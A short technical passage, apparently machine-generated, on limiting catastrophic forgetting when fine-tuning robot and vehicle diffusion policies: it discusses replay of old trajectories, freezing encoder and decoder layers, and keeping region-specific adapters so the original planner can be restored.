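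If the tests show forgetting, replay is a sensible first remedy. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) does this by applying the same denoising loss to new trajectories and to a matched set of old ones. Sheng and colleagues instead froze the image encoder and the first 11 of 16 decoder layers. Freezing limits how much the network can change but doesn't guarantee that it will retain its old behaviour.

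Forgetting matters less if the robot doesn't have to use the same weights in every setting. A vehicle with reliable positioning can load the original adapters in the old regions and the new ones in the new town. The old planner then stays unchanged, and the team can return to it if the new one fails.
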